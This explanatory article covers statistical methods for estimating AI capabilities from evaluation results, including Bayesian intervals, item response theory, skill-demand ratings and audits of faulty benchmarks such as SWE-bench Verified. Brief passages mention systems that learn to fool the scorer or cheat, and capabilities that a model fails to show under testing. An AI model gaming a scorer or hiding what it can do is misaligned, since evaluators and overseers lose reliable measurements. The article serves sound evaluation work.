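# Estimating what an AI system can do from evaluation results across task families

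## What a capability estimate is

A capability estimate is a statement of how likely an AI system is to succeed on a described kind of task under described conditions, including how uncertain the estimate is. To make one, evaluators collect tasks, each a problem with a fixed rule for scoring an answer. They run the system on each task and score every run (an attempt) as a success or a failure. A benchmark is a published collection of such tasks. A task family is a group of tasks whose outcomes tend to rise and fall together, because a system that is good at some of them is usually good at the rest. Evaluators then use the results to estimate how the system would do on tasks it hasn't attempted. Many of the methods for that step come from psychometrics, the science of measuring people's abilities with tests, and are decades older than language models.

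An evaluator has given a hypothetical agent one attempt at each of 33 tasks. The agent is a language model that can use a browser and run code.

| Task family | Tasks | Solved | Observed score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code repair | 10 | 9 | 90% |
| Data analysis | 10 | 6 | 60% |
| Web research | 10 | 4 | 40% |
| Form filling | 3 | 3 | 100% |
| All | 33 | 22 | 67% |

### Score, success on new tasks, and capability

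If an agent solves nine of ten code-repair tasks, its observed score is 90%. A firm thinking of buying the agent wants to know the chance that it will fix the next bug in the firm's own code. A safety evaluator may want to know how often the agent could succeed with better instructions, better tools or more time. People quote the 90% in answer to both questions, but it measures only how the agent did on those ten attempts.

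Estimating performance on new tasks from a score is a sampling problem. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the exact questions in a benchmark, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on all the similar questions it might have contained. If the evaluator ran the agent a hundred more times on each of the same ten code-repair tasks, she would know its benchmark accuracy almost exactly, but she would still have seen it attempt only ten tasks. Error bars on generalized accuracy are wider because they also have to account for which questions happened to be included in the test. NIST's summary of the work, *New Report* (2026), notes that two models can differ significantly in benchmark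 accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

Even the wider error bars assume that the tested tasks resemble a random draw from the tasks of interest. If the evaluator picked ten bugs because each came with a ready-made automatic check, the firm's bugs may be of a different kind, and no formula can correct for that difference.

Reading a score as a measurement also assumes that errors cancel. Jo and Wilson (2025), in *Position: AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability*, trace this habit to classical test theory, an account from the early twentieth century in which an observed score φ is a true score θ plus an error ε:

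φ = θ + ε, where ε averages zero.

Tests of people assume that careless mistakes and lucky guesses cancel out over enough questions. Jo and Wilson argue that this assumption fails for language models, because their results shift systematically with the phrasing of a question, the sampling settings and the surrounding context. If a clumsy prompt lowers the agent's web research score by ten percentage points, it does so on every attempt, so running a thousand attempts gives a more precise estimate that is still ten points too low.

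It is harder still to estimate what the agent could do under better handling. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) distinguishes competence (having a capability) from performance (showing it), and points out that a system may fail to show a capability it has. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin (2024) propose, roughly, that a model has a capability when it would reliably succeed if it "tried". The evaluator then has to find the conditions that amount to trying, which is called elicitation. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* mentions carefully written prompts and access to external tools as ways to do this. According to *The Elicitation Game*, people have drawn previously latent capabilities out of models well after their release.

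The agent's 4 of 10 on web research could easily be a case of this. Suppose its harness, the software that supplies a model with tools, memory and limits, cuts off every web page after 2,000 words, and three of the six failed tasks required a passage further down. With a better harness, the same model might solve seven. So a fairly scored success is decent evidence that the agent can do a task, while a failure is much weaker evidence that it cannot. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that it is difficult to prove with high confidence that a system cannot do a dangerous task, because performance depends so heavily on the test examples and the prompt.

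### Why one average misleads

Over all its tasks the agent solved 22 of 33, or 67%. Averaging the four family scores instead gives 72.5%. Both figures are correct, but they assume different mixes of work, and few users have either mix. Based on these scores, a firm whose work is four-fifths web research and one-fifth code repair should expect the agent to solve about 50% of its tasks, and a firm with the proportions reversed should expect about 80%. If the evaluator added twenty more form-filling tasks and the agent solved them all, its overall score would rise to 42 of 53, or 79%, without any change in the agent.

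The same is true of published benchmarks. *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2026) reports the scores of one model, DeepSeek-R1-Distilled-Qwen-14B, on four benchmarks that supposedly all test mathematical reasoning: 90.5% on GSM8K, 61.8% on OlymMATH Easy, 59.1% on GPQA and 13.3% on OlymMATH Hard. The average is 56%, but it would be hard to name a kind of problem on which we should expect the model to score 56%. The lower scores also have different causes. The reasoning in GPQA is less demanding than in OlymMATH Easy, but GPQA also requires a good deal of scientific knowledge. Zhou and colleagues conclude that an aggregate score depends on both the benchmark and the system, so it cannot serve as a fixed property of the system.

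An average also gives every task the same weight, however hard it is. Lalor, Wu and Yu object in *Building an Evaluation Scale using Item Response Theory* (2016) that tasks which every system solves, or none does, provide no useful information about the systems. For each of two sets of 90 sentence pairs, they asked nearly 1,000 crowd workers whether the first sentence of each pair implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. They used the answers to estimate how hard each pair was, drop the pairs that fitted the statistical model badly, and place a neural network on the same scale as the workers.

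On the easier set's implication pairs the network was right 96.5% of the time, and yet its ability score put it at only the 45th percentile of the workers, because almost everybody found those pairs easy. On the easier contradiction pairs it was right less often, 87.9% of the time, and stood at the 94th percentile. On the harder contradiction pairs its accuracy fell to 78.9%, while its ability score went from 1.54 to 1.78 standard deviations above the average worker, which is to say it hardly moved. (The comparison is a little loose, since the accuracies come from a larger pool of pairs than the ability scores.)

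Models can also have the same average score on two sets of questions but give more consistent results from one attempt to the next on one of them. NIST compares two parts of the benchmark BIG-Bench Hard on which a group of models averaged roughly 83%. One part consists of word problems about small tables, and the other of judgements on whether an argument is valid. On the table problems, the models' results varied less between attempts at the same question, and more between different questions, than they did on the arguments. This matters to anyone who plans to let a system try again, because when failures cluster on particular questions, a second attempt at those questions will mostly fail as well.

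### Success probabilities, priors and intervals

The agent's 67% also doesn't show how few attempts it is based on, and the table's 100% for form filling is based on only three. To do better, the evaluator treats the observed score as evidence about an unknown success probability, p, which is the share of new tasks of the same kind that the agent would solve in the long run. Chance can move the score further from p than people tend to expect. An agent with p = 0.6 on data analysis solves exactly six of ten tasks only a quarter of the time, and about one time in six it solves four or fewer. The gap between this agent's 6 of 10 on data analysis and its 4 of 10 on web research could therefore be luck.

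A prior is a probability distribution over the unknown quantity before the data come in, and a posterior is the distribution afterwards. Suppose the evaluator thinks that the agent is either a mediocre form filler, which succeeds half the time, or a good one, which succeeds nine times in ten, and gives each possibility 50%. The agent then fills in three forms out of three. A mediocre one would manage that with probability 0.5³ = 0.125, a good one with probability 0.9³ = 0.729. Bayes' rule reweights each possibility by how well it predicted the result:

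0.729 / (0.125 + 0.729) = 0.85.

She now thinks there is an 85% chance that the agent is good at forms, up from 50%, which leaves a 15% chance that it isn't.

In practice p can take any value from 0 to 1, so the posterior is a curve, which evaluators summarise with an interval. If every value of p is equally plausible at the start (a flat prior), three successes in three attempts put 95% of the posterior between 0.40 and 0.99. For code repair, with nine successes in ten attempts, the 95% interval runs from 0.59 to 0.98. The perfect record is compatible with a much lower p because it includes only three attempts.

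The usual textbook formula for an error bar is √(p(1−p)/n), where p is the observed score and n is the number of tasks. It gives zero for a score of three out of three, though three tasks are too few to establish the success rate with certainty. *Position: Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals With Fewer Than a Few Hundred Datapoints* (2025) tests this kind of interval on 80,000 simulated evaluations of 3 to 100 tasks. Of the methods compared, only Bayesian intervals and the Wilson interval, an older correction of the textbook formula, contained the true value about as often as they should when there were few tasks.

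Using the flat prior, a full capability estimate for web research might read: "With this harness, these instructions and one attempt per task, there is a 95% probability that the agent's chance of success on new web-research tasks like the ten in the test is between 0.17 and 0.69." This is more useful than "the agent scores 40%" because it includes the uncertainty and the test conditions.

### The response matrix and the logistic function

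When several systems have attempted the same tasks, the evaluator can arrange the results in a response matrix, with a row for each system, a column for each task, and a 1 in each cell where the system succeeded.

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| System B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| System C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |

The rows describe systems and the columns describe tasks. Tasks 1 and 4 don't distinguish between the systems, because every system got the same result on them. The agent and system B have the same total score but failed different tasks, so a method that allows some tasks to distinguish ability more sharply than others may produce different ability estimates for them.

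Such methods treat ability as latent, a number that nobody observes and that the evaluator infers from the pattern of ones and zeros. They place the ability of a system and the difficulty of a task on a single line, and turn the gap between them into a chance of success by means of the logistic function:

σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

When a system's ability equals a task's difficulty (a gap of 0), its chance of success is 0.50. The chance is 0.73 if its ability is one unit higher and 0.27 if it is one unit lower. The curve flattens towards both ends, so increasing the gap from 0 to 1 adds 23 percentage points, while increasing it from 2 to 3 adds only 7 (from 0.88 to 0.95). A small gain in score near the top of a benchmark can therefore represent as much added ability as a large gain in the middle.

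Georg Rasch, a Danish mathematician, published a model of this form in 1960, with one ability for each person and one difficulty for each question. In 1968 Allan Birnbaum let questions also differ in how sharply they separate strong candidates from weak ones. Test makers now use item response theory, which grew from these models, to help build and score exams such as the SAT and the GRE. Lalor and colleagues believed they were the first to apply it to natural language processing, in 2016. Other researchers have since used it to shorten benchmarks and to choose questions adaptively, and *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) applies it to the benchmarks themselves. A known weakness, as Zhou and colleagues point out, is that the fitted abilities and difficulties depend on which systems and tasks were in the pool, and in AI that pool goes out of date quickly.

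### What rests on the estimate, and the order of the work

Developers use capability estimates to decide whether to release a system and with what safeguards. A safety policy may set in advance a level of some dangerous capability that requires stronger protections, and someone then has to judge whether a new system has reached it. Forecasters extrapolate trends in summary measures, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which the research organisation Epoch AI combines 41 benchmarks on one scale, and the time horizon used by the evaluation group METR. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, at which METR predicts a system will succeed half the time.

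Which error is more harmful depends on how the estimate is used. A firm that buys the agent loses by overestimating it. For someone checking it against a danger threshold, an underestimate is worse, so the AI Security Institute presents good elicitation as a guard against underestimating models. A forecaster can tolerate a constant error but not one that changes over time, for example because newer systems get better harnesses. Combining benchmarks does not remove these errors. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the technical paper behind Epoch's index, notes that scores often depend heavily on the prompt, the surrounding software and the computing budget, and that these often differ from the set-ups people use in practice.

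The whole procedure has no settled standard. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a draft open for comment until March 2026, says that consistent practices are only beginning to emerge. The work roughly follows the order below, but an evaluator who finds a problem late, such as a system that has learned to fool the scorer, has to start again.

1. Choose the tasks, decide which skills each one requires, and fix the scoring rule.
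2. Update the estimate for each skill after every success or failure.
3. Put an interval on each estimate, and let results from other families inform those with few tasks (pooling).
4. If several systems have attempted the same tasks, fit latent abilities and task difficulties to the response matrix.
5. Where a decision needs a summary, combine the results into an index, a profile of abilities or a time horizon.
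6. Vary the prompt wording and the test set-up, and see how far the estimate moves.
7. Look for successes that do not reflect ability, whether from test answers in the training data or from cheating.
8. Check the estimate's predictions against new tasks, and report it with its conditions and its interval.

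## Choosing tasks, linking them to skills and scoring them

### Defining a family and its population

"Web research" is too vague to sample from. The evaluator needs a rule that lets a colleague decide whether a new task belongs to the family. She also needs a population, the full set of tasks that the results should describe, with each kind as common as it is in real use. For the firm considering buying the agent, the population might be every question its analysts looked up on the web last quarter, provided somebody can check the answer. She lists those questions, draws ten at random, and records which ones she has to discard and why. If she discards everything behind a login page, her estimate covers only research that needs no login.

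How tasks are selected from a family matters as much as how the family is defined. Ten questions about one company's website fit the definition of web research, but the agent will probably get most of them right or most of them wrong, so they provide less evidence about its web research skill than ten questions about ten websites.

### How many tasks, and how many attempts at each

Suppose an evaluator can run only ten attempts in a task family. She could give the agent ten tasks once each, or one task ten times. If the one task happens to be easy, ten successes show little beyond the agent's ability to do that task. Repeating a task averages out the luck in the agent's behaviour, but using different tasks also averages out the luck in which tasks she drew.

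How much this matters depends on the intraclass correlation, ρ, which is the share of the variation between single attempts that comes from differences between tasks. If ρ is 1, the agent always gets the same result on a given task and repeats are useless. If ρ is 0, every task is equally hard for it, and she can spend her attempts however she likes. With M tasks and R attempts at each, the variance of the observed score around the success probability p is

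p(1 − p)/(MR) × (1 + (R − 1)ρ).

*How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) measured ρ for several models on a code benchmark and found values from 0.59 to 0.95. For a system with p = 0.6, those two values give the following standard errors (the typical distance between the score and p), in percentage points:

| Ten attempts spent as | ρ = 0.59 | ρ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 tasks, once each | 15 | 15 |
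| 5 tasks, twice each | 20 | 22 |
| 2 tasks, five times each | 28 | 34 |
| 1 task, ten times | 39 | 48 |

Even unlimited repeats of the same tasks can remove at most 1 − ρ of the variance left after one attempt at each, which is 41% at the low end of that range and 5% at the high end. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) reports a similar pattern for MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, where differences between questions made up about 80% of the variance. The paper's planning method therefore added questions first and tried other prompt wordings only after using all 200 available questions.

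Repeats make more sense when tasks are expensive to write. If a new task costs C times as much as an attempt, the best number of attempts per task is roughly

R = √(C(1 − ρ)/ρ).

When a task costs as much as twenty attempts, this gives about four attempts per task for ρ = 0.59 and one for ρ = 0.95. The evaluator also needs some repeats to estimate ρ. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) uses three runs because a design with a single run can't measure its own noise. A sensible compromise is to try most tasks once and a random subset three times.

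All this assumes she wants to know about new tasks. If she only wants the score on a fixed benchmark of N tasks, the variance from differences between tasks is multiplied by (1 − M/N), as in the sampling formula that *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) uses for benchmark subsets. This variance reaches zero when she runs the whole benchmark, and only repeats can then reduce the variance that remains.

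How to divide tasks between families depends on the decision the results will inform. For the firm whose work is four-fifths web research and one-fifth code repair, suppose the agent's true success rates match its scores of 40% on web research and 90% on code repair. If 30 tasks are split evenly, the standard error of the firm's overall estimate is 10.2 percentage points. Giving 26 tasks to web research and 4 to code repair lowers it to 8.3. But four tasks are far too few to estimate code repair separately, so an evaluator who has to report on each family should split the 30 tasks more evenly.

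### A yes/no table of tasks and skills

Families group tasks by what the user wants done. To explain a failure or predict success on a new mix of tasks, the evaluator also has to specify which skills each task requires. The simplest way to record this is a Q-matrix, a table with a 1 wherever a task requires a skill and a 0 elsewhere.

| Task | Web search | Calculation | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|
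| A. Find the year a museum opened | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B. Total a column of expenses | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| C. Look up two populations and work out their ratio | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| D. Correct a program that computes averages wrongly | 0 | 1 | 1 |

If the agent solves B and D but fails A and C, web search is probably the weak skill. If it fails only D, its success on B suggests that the problem is coding rather than calculation, though one failure is weak evidence. If the evaluator had used only tasks like C, the columns for search and calculation would be identical, and the evaluator couldn't tell the two skills apart no matter how many attempts the agent made. So every skill needs some tasks that use it without the other skills it usually appears with.

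The table doesn't show how skills combine. If task C requires both of its skills, and the agent searches successfully 60% of the time and, independently, calculates correctly 90% of the time, its chance of completing C is 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54. But a website may publish the ratio, in which case an agent that searches well can skip the arithmetic. Psychometricians call skills compensatory when strength in one can make up for weakness in another. The evaluator has to decide whether a task's skills are compensatory.

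An older method, the linear logistic test model of 1973, uses the table to predict difficulty. Each skill k adds a fixed amount ηₖ, so the difficulty of task i is

bᵢ = Σₖ qᵢₖ ηₖ,

where qᵢₖ is the entry in the table. If search adds 0.8 and calculation 0.5, task C has difficulty 1.3, and a system of ability 1 solves it with probability σ(1 − 1.3) = 0.43. This works for tasks that nobody has attempted yet. Its drawback, as Zhou and colleagues point out, is that each system gets only one ability, so the model can't show that an agent codes well and searches badly. Cognitive diagnostic models start from the same kind of table and do produce a profile of skills.

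### Rating how much of each skill a task demands

If tasks are labelled only 1 or 0 for "calculation", adding two numbers and solving a differential equation both get a 1. In a paper that first appeared in March 2025, Zhou and colleagues replace the ones and zeros with levels from 0 to 5+. They wrote 18 rubrics: eleven for cognitive abilities such as logical reasoning, five for areas of knowledge, and two for how unusual a task is and how long it takes, which can make it harder without requiring more skill. Each rubric describes every level and gives three example tasks per level. A puzzle about where Sally will look for a marble that Anne has moved might rate 4 for modelling other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning. A nineteenth measure, unguessability, is the chance that a random guess is wrong, which is 75% for a question with four options.

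GPT-4o then rated 16,108 tasks from 20 benchmarks on all 18 scales. To check the ratings, five people rated a sample, with an average agreement of 0.83 (1 would be perfect), and then settled on a consensus. GPT-4o's agreement with that consensus ranged from 0.75 to 0.94 across the scales and averaged 0.86. This is good evidence that the rubrics mean roughly the same thing to people and to the model. It doesn't establish that the levels are correct, and Zhou and colleagues say that no true values exist to compare them with.

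The ratings showed that some benchmarks don't measure what their names suggest. A Civil Service Examination benchmark that supposedly tests logical reasoning also makes considerable demands on most of the other scales. Several benchmarks of reasoning about time cover such a narrow range of difficulty that they can hardly separate a good system from a very good one.

Zhou and colleagues build an ability profile one scale at a time. At each level of a scale, they keep only the tasks that make no higher demand on any other scale, calculate the share that the model solves, and fit a logistic curve through the points. The model's ability is the level at which the curve passes 50%. For Llama-3.1-405B on knowledge of natural science, 3,785 tasks pass this filter, and the model has an ability of 4.3 and an accuracy of 62% on those tasks. Adding hundreds of copies of the level-5 tasks would push the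 accuracy below 40%, but the ability would stay at 4.3. Testing other models wouldn't change it either. However, the fit assumes zero success at level 20 by including an artificial point there, which carries half the total weight. Abilities above 5, where the battery has few tasks, should therefore be treated as rough estimates.

We can also use a profile to explain a failure. If a system has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales and a task demands 0, 4, 1 and 0, we should expect it to fail because the task demands 4 on the second scale and the system's ability there is only 2. To predict success, Zhou and colleagues trained a separate statistical model (a random forest) for each of 15 language models, using only the 19 ratings of each task as inputs. They compared this method with a random forest that uses word embeddings of the question, and with a version of Llama-3.1-8B fine-tuned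 to predict success from the question's text. The table gives the AUROC, the chance that a predictor ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure. Random guessing has an AUROC of 0.5.

| Predicting success on | Demand ratings | Word embeddings | Fine-tuned Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unseen tasks of familiar types | 0.839 | 0.805 | 0.840 |
| Task types left out of training | 0.810 | 0.740 | 0.788 |
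| Whole benchmarks left out of training | 0.747 | 0.480 | 0.692 |

The ratings are no better than the fine-tuned model on familiar material, but they hold up better on new material. On benchmarks left out of training, their predicted probabilities missed the actual success rates by 4 percentage points on average, against 12 for the fine-tuned model. The results are less encouraging for strong reasoning models. For OpenAI's o1, the AUROC falls from 0.853 on familiar types to 0.710 on new benchmarks. Zhou and colleagues attribute this drop mainly to training data that covers too few combinations of demands, and partly to a shortage of very hard tasks.

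Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary of the work for a general audience, claims an accuracy of about 88% in predicting how models such as GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B perform on new tasks. The tables in the 2025 paper report AUROC, which is not the percentage of predictions that are right. The AUROCs for those two models are 0.88 and 0.87 on familiar types of task, and 0.83 and 0.82 on new benchmarks.

Zhou and colleagues also found that unusualness, length and guessability predict success fairly well on their own, so some of the predictive power comes from how the benchmarks were built and has little to do with skill. Their filter for "no higher demand" depends on which demands occur together in the battery, and the curves for modelling other minds are based on only about 300 tasks. The rubrics cover text and include no scale for navigation, and few of the tasks require the kind of interaction that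 makes up most of our agent's work. Other researchers have still built on the ratings. *Scales++* (2025) uses them to pick small subsets of tasks for more efficient testing, and *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) uses them to help measure propensities, the ways a system tends to behave.

Our evaluator can't fit 18 curves with only 33 tasks. She can still rate her tasks with the rubrics and check whether the six web-research tasks the system failed were more demanding than the four it succeeded at.

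### When the scorer is wrong

So far every success has counted as a success. If the scorer rejects a share a of correct answers and accepts a share b of wrong ones, a system that truly succeeds with probability p will appear to succeed with probability

p(1 − a) + (1 − p)b.

With a = 0.10 and b = 0.05, a system at 60% appears to be at 56%, and one at 90% appears to be at 81.5%. The better system's measured rate falls further, so the gap between the two shrinks, and running more attempts won't restore the gap.

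Three audits in 2026 showed how common such faults are, but each selected its tasks differently.

| Benchmark | Tasks reviewed in depth | Found faulty | Share of the whole benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | All 350 | 147 | 42% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 138 of 500, all ones a model often failed | 82 (59.4% of the 138) | At least 16% |
| SWE-bench Pro, public part | 286 of 731, all flagged by a filter | 200 or 249 | 27% or 34% |

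FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems written and vetted by experts. In May, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After human checks, it released a new version on 12 June. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones. The review covered the whole set, so these 147 problems give a rate of 42% for the benchmark.

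SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real bugs from open-source Python projects, and a system passes a task if its fix passes the project's tests. For OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), at least six engineers reviewed each of the 138 tasks that the model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. They found 82 of these tasks (59.4%) faulty, but that rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because tasks that a model fails are more likely to be faulty. The 82 tasks are 16.4% of the benchmark, and nobody knows how many of the other 362 are faulty. If no system could pass those 82 legitimately, the highest legitimate score would be 83.6%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%.

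In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details that a correct fix didn't need. One test imports a function called `get_annotation`, which the task description never mentions, so a working solution that uses any other name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things the description left out. For example, one description covers a single bug in a mathematical function, but the tests cover three. An audit that starts from failures will find many faults like these but miss most of the tests that let wrong answers through.

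OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but withdrew the recommendation after its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's public tasks are broken. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of these to be broken, while engineers, with five reviewing each task, judged 249 to be broken. The true rate would be higher if the filter missed any broken tasks. The engineers identified tests that check too little as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% for the agents.

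*SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post written the day after OpenAI's original recommendation, had already reported such tests as the most common fault in 100 randomly chosen tasks. A random sample is better than a filtered one for estimating how common a fault is, although the post relied on Claude for the analyses it quotes. In one example, the tests preserved an old bug, so a correct solution would fail.

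Our evaluator should reread successes as well as failures. Suppose she checks only the six failed web-research tasks, finds that the scorer rejected "1.2 million" because the answer key has "1,200,000", and raises the score to 5 of 10. She has corrected only errors that lowered the score, and one of the four original successes might be a lucky guess with an invented source. A language model used as the scorer may also be biased towards one system's answers. *Ask Which, Not How Good* shows that adding judges reduces this kind of error but adding tasks does not.

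### What to record for each attempt

Once a scorer turns out to be wrong, the evaluator has to rescore old attempts, which she can't do if she kept only totals. Results for each task and system also let her estimate ρ, and use statistical checks for wrong answer keys like the one in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*. The set-up needs the same care. On FrontierMath, for example, Epoch AI allows a model 1,000,000 tokens, makes it answer once it reaches 660,000, and stops any piece of code after 30 seconds. A run with other limits is a different test. At a minimum, each attempt should have its own row with these entries:

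| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Task and version | Web research 7, version 2, with its family and required skills |
| System | Exact model version and date of the run |
| Set-up | Harness version, full prompt, tools, sampling settings, token and time limits |
| Attempt number | 2 of 3 |
| Output | Final answer and full transcript |
| How it ended | Answered, refused, ran out of tokens, or the harness crashed |
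| Score | Failure under scorer version 1; success after review by hand, with the reason |
| Cost | Tokens, minutes and money |

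## Updating a skill estimate after each success or failure

Once each attempt has its own row, the evaluator can revise her estimate of a skill after each one instead of waiting for the test to end. If a task needs only one skill, she only has to add one to a count.

### One skill: the Beta distribution

The evaluator can describe what she believes about the success probability p with a Beta distribution, a curve over the range from 0 to 1 with two settings, a and b. The height of the curve at p is proportional to

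p^(a−1) × (1 − p)^(b−1).

The Beta(a, b) curve is flat when a and b are both 1. Its mean is a/(a + b), so raising a moves it towards 1 and raising b moves it towards 0. If the agent succeeds, Bayes' rule multiplies the curve by p, the probability of a success. This raises the exponent of p by one, so Beta(a, b) becomes Beta(a + 1, b). A failure multiplies the curve by 1 − p and gives Beta(a, b + 1).

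Suppose she starts from the flat prior, and the agent succeeds twice, fails once and succeeds again.

| After | Distribution | Mean | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attempts | Beta(1, 1) | 0.50 | 0.03 to 0.98 |
| Success | Beta(2, 1) | 0.67 | 0.16 to 0.99 |
| Success | Beta(3, 1) | 0.75 | 0.29 to 0.99 |
| Failure | Beta(3, 2) | 0.60 | 0.19 to 0.93 |
| Success | Beta(4, 2) | 0.67 | 0.28 to 0.95 |

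The width of the interval falls from 0.95 to 0.66 over the four attempts, although the failure widens it slightly because it conflicts with the two successes before it. The final distribution depends only on the numbers of successes and failures, not on their order.

After S successes in n attempts, the mean is

(a + S)/(a + b + n).

A Beta(a, b) prior therefore carries the same weight as a + b earlier attempts, and it matters most when there are few real ones. Suppose a second evaluator expects the agent to succeed 80% of the time and starts with Beta(8, 2), while a third expects 20% and starts with Beta(2, 8). After the same four attempts, their means are 0.79 and 0.36. If the agent's total reaches 75 successes in 100 attempts, the means are 0.75 and 0.70. A flat prior is the usual choice when an evaluator knows nothing about the skill, though the agent's results in other task families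 can supply a better one.

Even a flat prior pulls estimates towards one half. Our agent completed all three forms it attempted, which gives Beta(4, 1) with a mean of 0.80, and nine out of ten code repairs, which gives Beta(10, 2) with a mean of 0.83. *Bayesian-Agent* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) works out when this pull reduces error. For four attempts by an agent with p = 0.6, the root-mean-square error is 24 percentage points for the raw score and 17 for the posterior mean. If p is 0.95, the raw score's error is only 11 points, while the posterior mean's is still 17. With ten attempts, the posterior mean has the smaller error as long as p is between 0.14 and 0.86. An evaluator who expects a skill to be close to perfect should therefore use a prior that reflects this.

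The update needs only the outcome. *Learning of Agent Capability Models with Applications in Multi-agent Planning* (Zhang and Kambhampati, 2014) uses it to learn what a team member can do when an observer sees only the start and end of each job. Its example is a manager who knows how many parcels a courier delivered but not how the courier delivered them.

### When a task needs two skills

In the earlier task, the agent looks up two populations and calculates their ratio. Its chance of success is c × s, where c is its chance of calculating correctly and s is its chance of searching successfully.

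Suppose earlier tasks have left calculation at Beta(9, 1), with a mean of 0.90, and search at Beta(5, 5), with a mean of 0.50. A success on the combined task is easy to deal with. Both skills must have worked, so the evaluator adds a success to each and gets Beta(10, 1) and Beta(6, 5). A failure has three possible explanations:

| What went wrong | Probability | Calculation | Search |
|---|---|---|---|
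| Search only | 0.82 | Beta(10, 1) | Beta(5, 6) |
| Calculation only | 0.09 | Beta(9, 2) | Beta(6, 5) |
| Both | 0.09 | Beta(9, 2) | Beta(5, 6) |

The first probability is the chance that calculation works and search doesn't (0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45) divided by the chance that the task fails (0.55). Averaging over the three rows lowers the estimate for calculation from 0.900 to 0.893 and the estimate for search from 0.500 to 0.463. The estimate for search, the weaker skill, drops about five times as far because search is more likely to have caused the failure. If the evaluator had counted the failure against both skills, the estimate for calculation would have fallen to 0.818.

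The result is a weighted mixture of three pairs of Beta distributions, in which the two skills are no longer independent. If the agent later turns out to be bad at calculation, calculation probably caused the earlier failure, and the evaluator should raise her estimate of its search skill again. Further failures on combined tasks add more cases to the mixture.

Bijl (2024), in *Tracking Student Skills Real-Time Through a Continuous-Variable Dynamic Bayesian Network*, keeps each skill's mixture but drops the link between skills. In our example, his method would store calculation as 82% Beta(10, 1) and 18% Beta(9, 2), store search in the same way, and treat the two as independent at the next update. This makes updates fast enough for a live tutoring program but loses some information. If the agent then failed five tasks that need only calculation, the exact method would raise the search estimate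 from 0.463 to 0.481, while Bijl's would leave it at 0.463.

His method can also handle tasks that a student can solve with either of two skills, where the success probability is 1 − (1 − c)(1 − s). A failure is then simple to interpret, because both skills must have failed, but a success could have come from either skill or both. Bijl tried the method on about 100 students, who felt that its estimates of their abilities were realistic. He hasn't compared its predictions statistically with those of rival methods, partly because he knows of no large data set that links exercises to skills in enough detail.

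He also points out that solving a combined exercise requires recognising which steps to take, which isn't part of either skill. An agent that never realises it needs to search will fail, and the update will wrongly lower the estimate of its search skill. The best remedy is to read the transcript. If it shows that the agent found the wrong populations but divided them correctly, the evaluator can record a search failure and a calculation success, without a formula for apportioning the failure between the two skills.

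### Measurement layouts

*Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation* (Burden, Voudouris and colleagues, 2023) describes a more general method, called a measurement layout, that keeps the links between skills that Bijl's method drops. The evaluator draws a diagram connecting each task's demands to the abilities that might meet them, and writes a formula for each connection, typically a logistic function of the gap between an ability and a demand. She multiplies the formulas' outputs when every ability is necessary, and adds them when one ability can make up for another. A computer then samples thousands of combinations of ability values, most often choosing those that best fit the prior and all the evaluation results. Each sample contains a value for every ability, so the samples preserve the links between them.

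Burden and colleagues first applied this to 68 entries in a competition in which agents search for a reward in a simulated 3D arena. The layout includes two abilities, navigation and vision, as well as a preference for left or right and a noise level. One entry solved 54% of 69 tasks, and the layout estimated its navigation ability at 2.50 ± 1.08 on a scale from 0 to 5.3, a wide margin for so many tasks. Even so, for entries that solved between 20% and 70% of the tasks, the layout predicted results on held-out tasks better than the entry's average score did.

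Nobody knows the true abilities of those entries, so Burden and colleagues split into two teams for a second test. One team invented 30 agents with known strengths and weaknesses and simulated their results on tests of object permanence, the understanding that an object still exists when it is out of sight. The other team had to infer these strengths and weaknesses from the results, and described about 75% of the agents correctly. It did especially well with agents that had a single weak skill, but it failed to identify the "fraudsters", which had no object permanence and relied on tricks such as going to the place where they last saw the reward.

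One agent could pass object permanence tests only when they involved cups. The layout had no entry for the type of test, so the second team concluded that the agent lacked object permanence and had trouble with platforms, which appeared in every test without cups. Across all 30 agents, the typical error in estimating object permanence was 0.28 on a scale from 0 to 1. Among the 13 agents whose design used only features in the layout, it was 0.13. The accuracy of the estimates therefore depends on how complete the evaluator's list of what can make a task difficult is, and she can't tell from the sampling whether something is missing.

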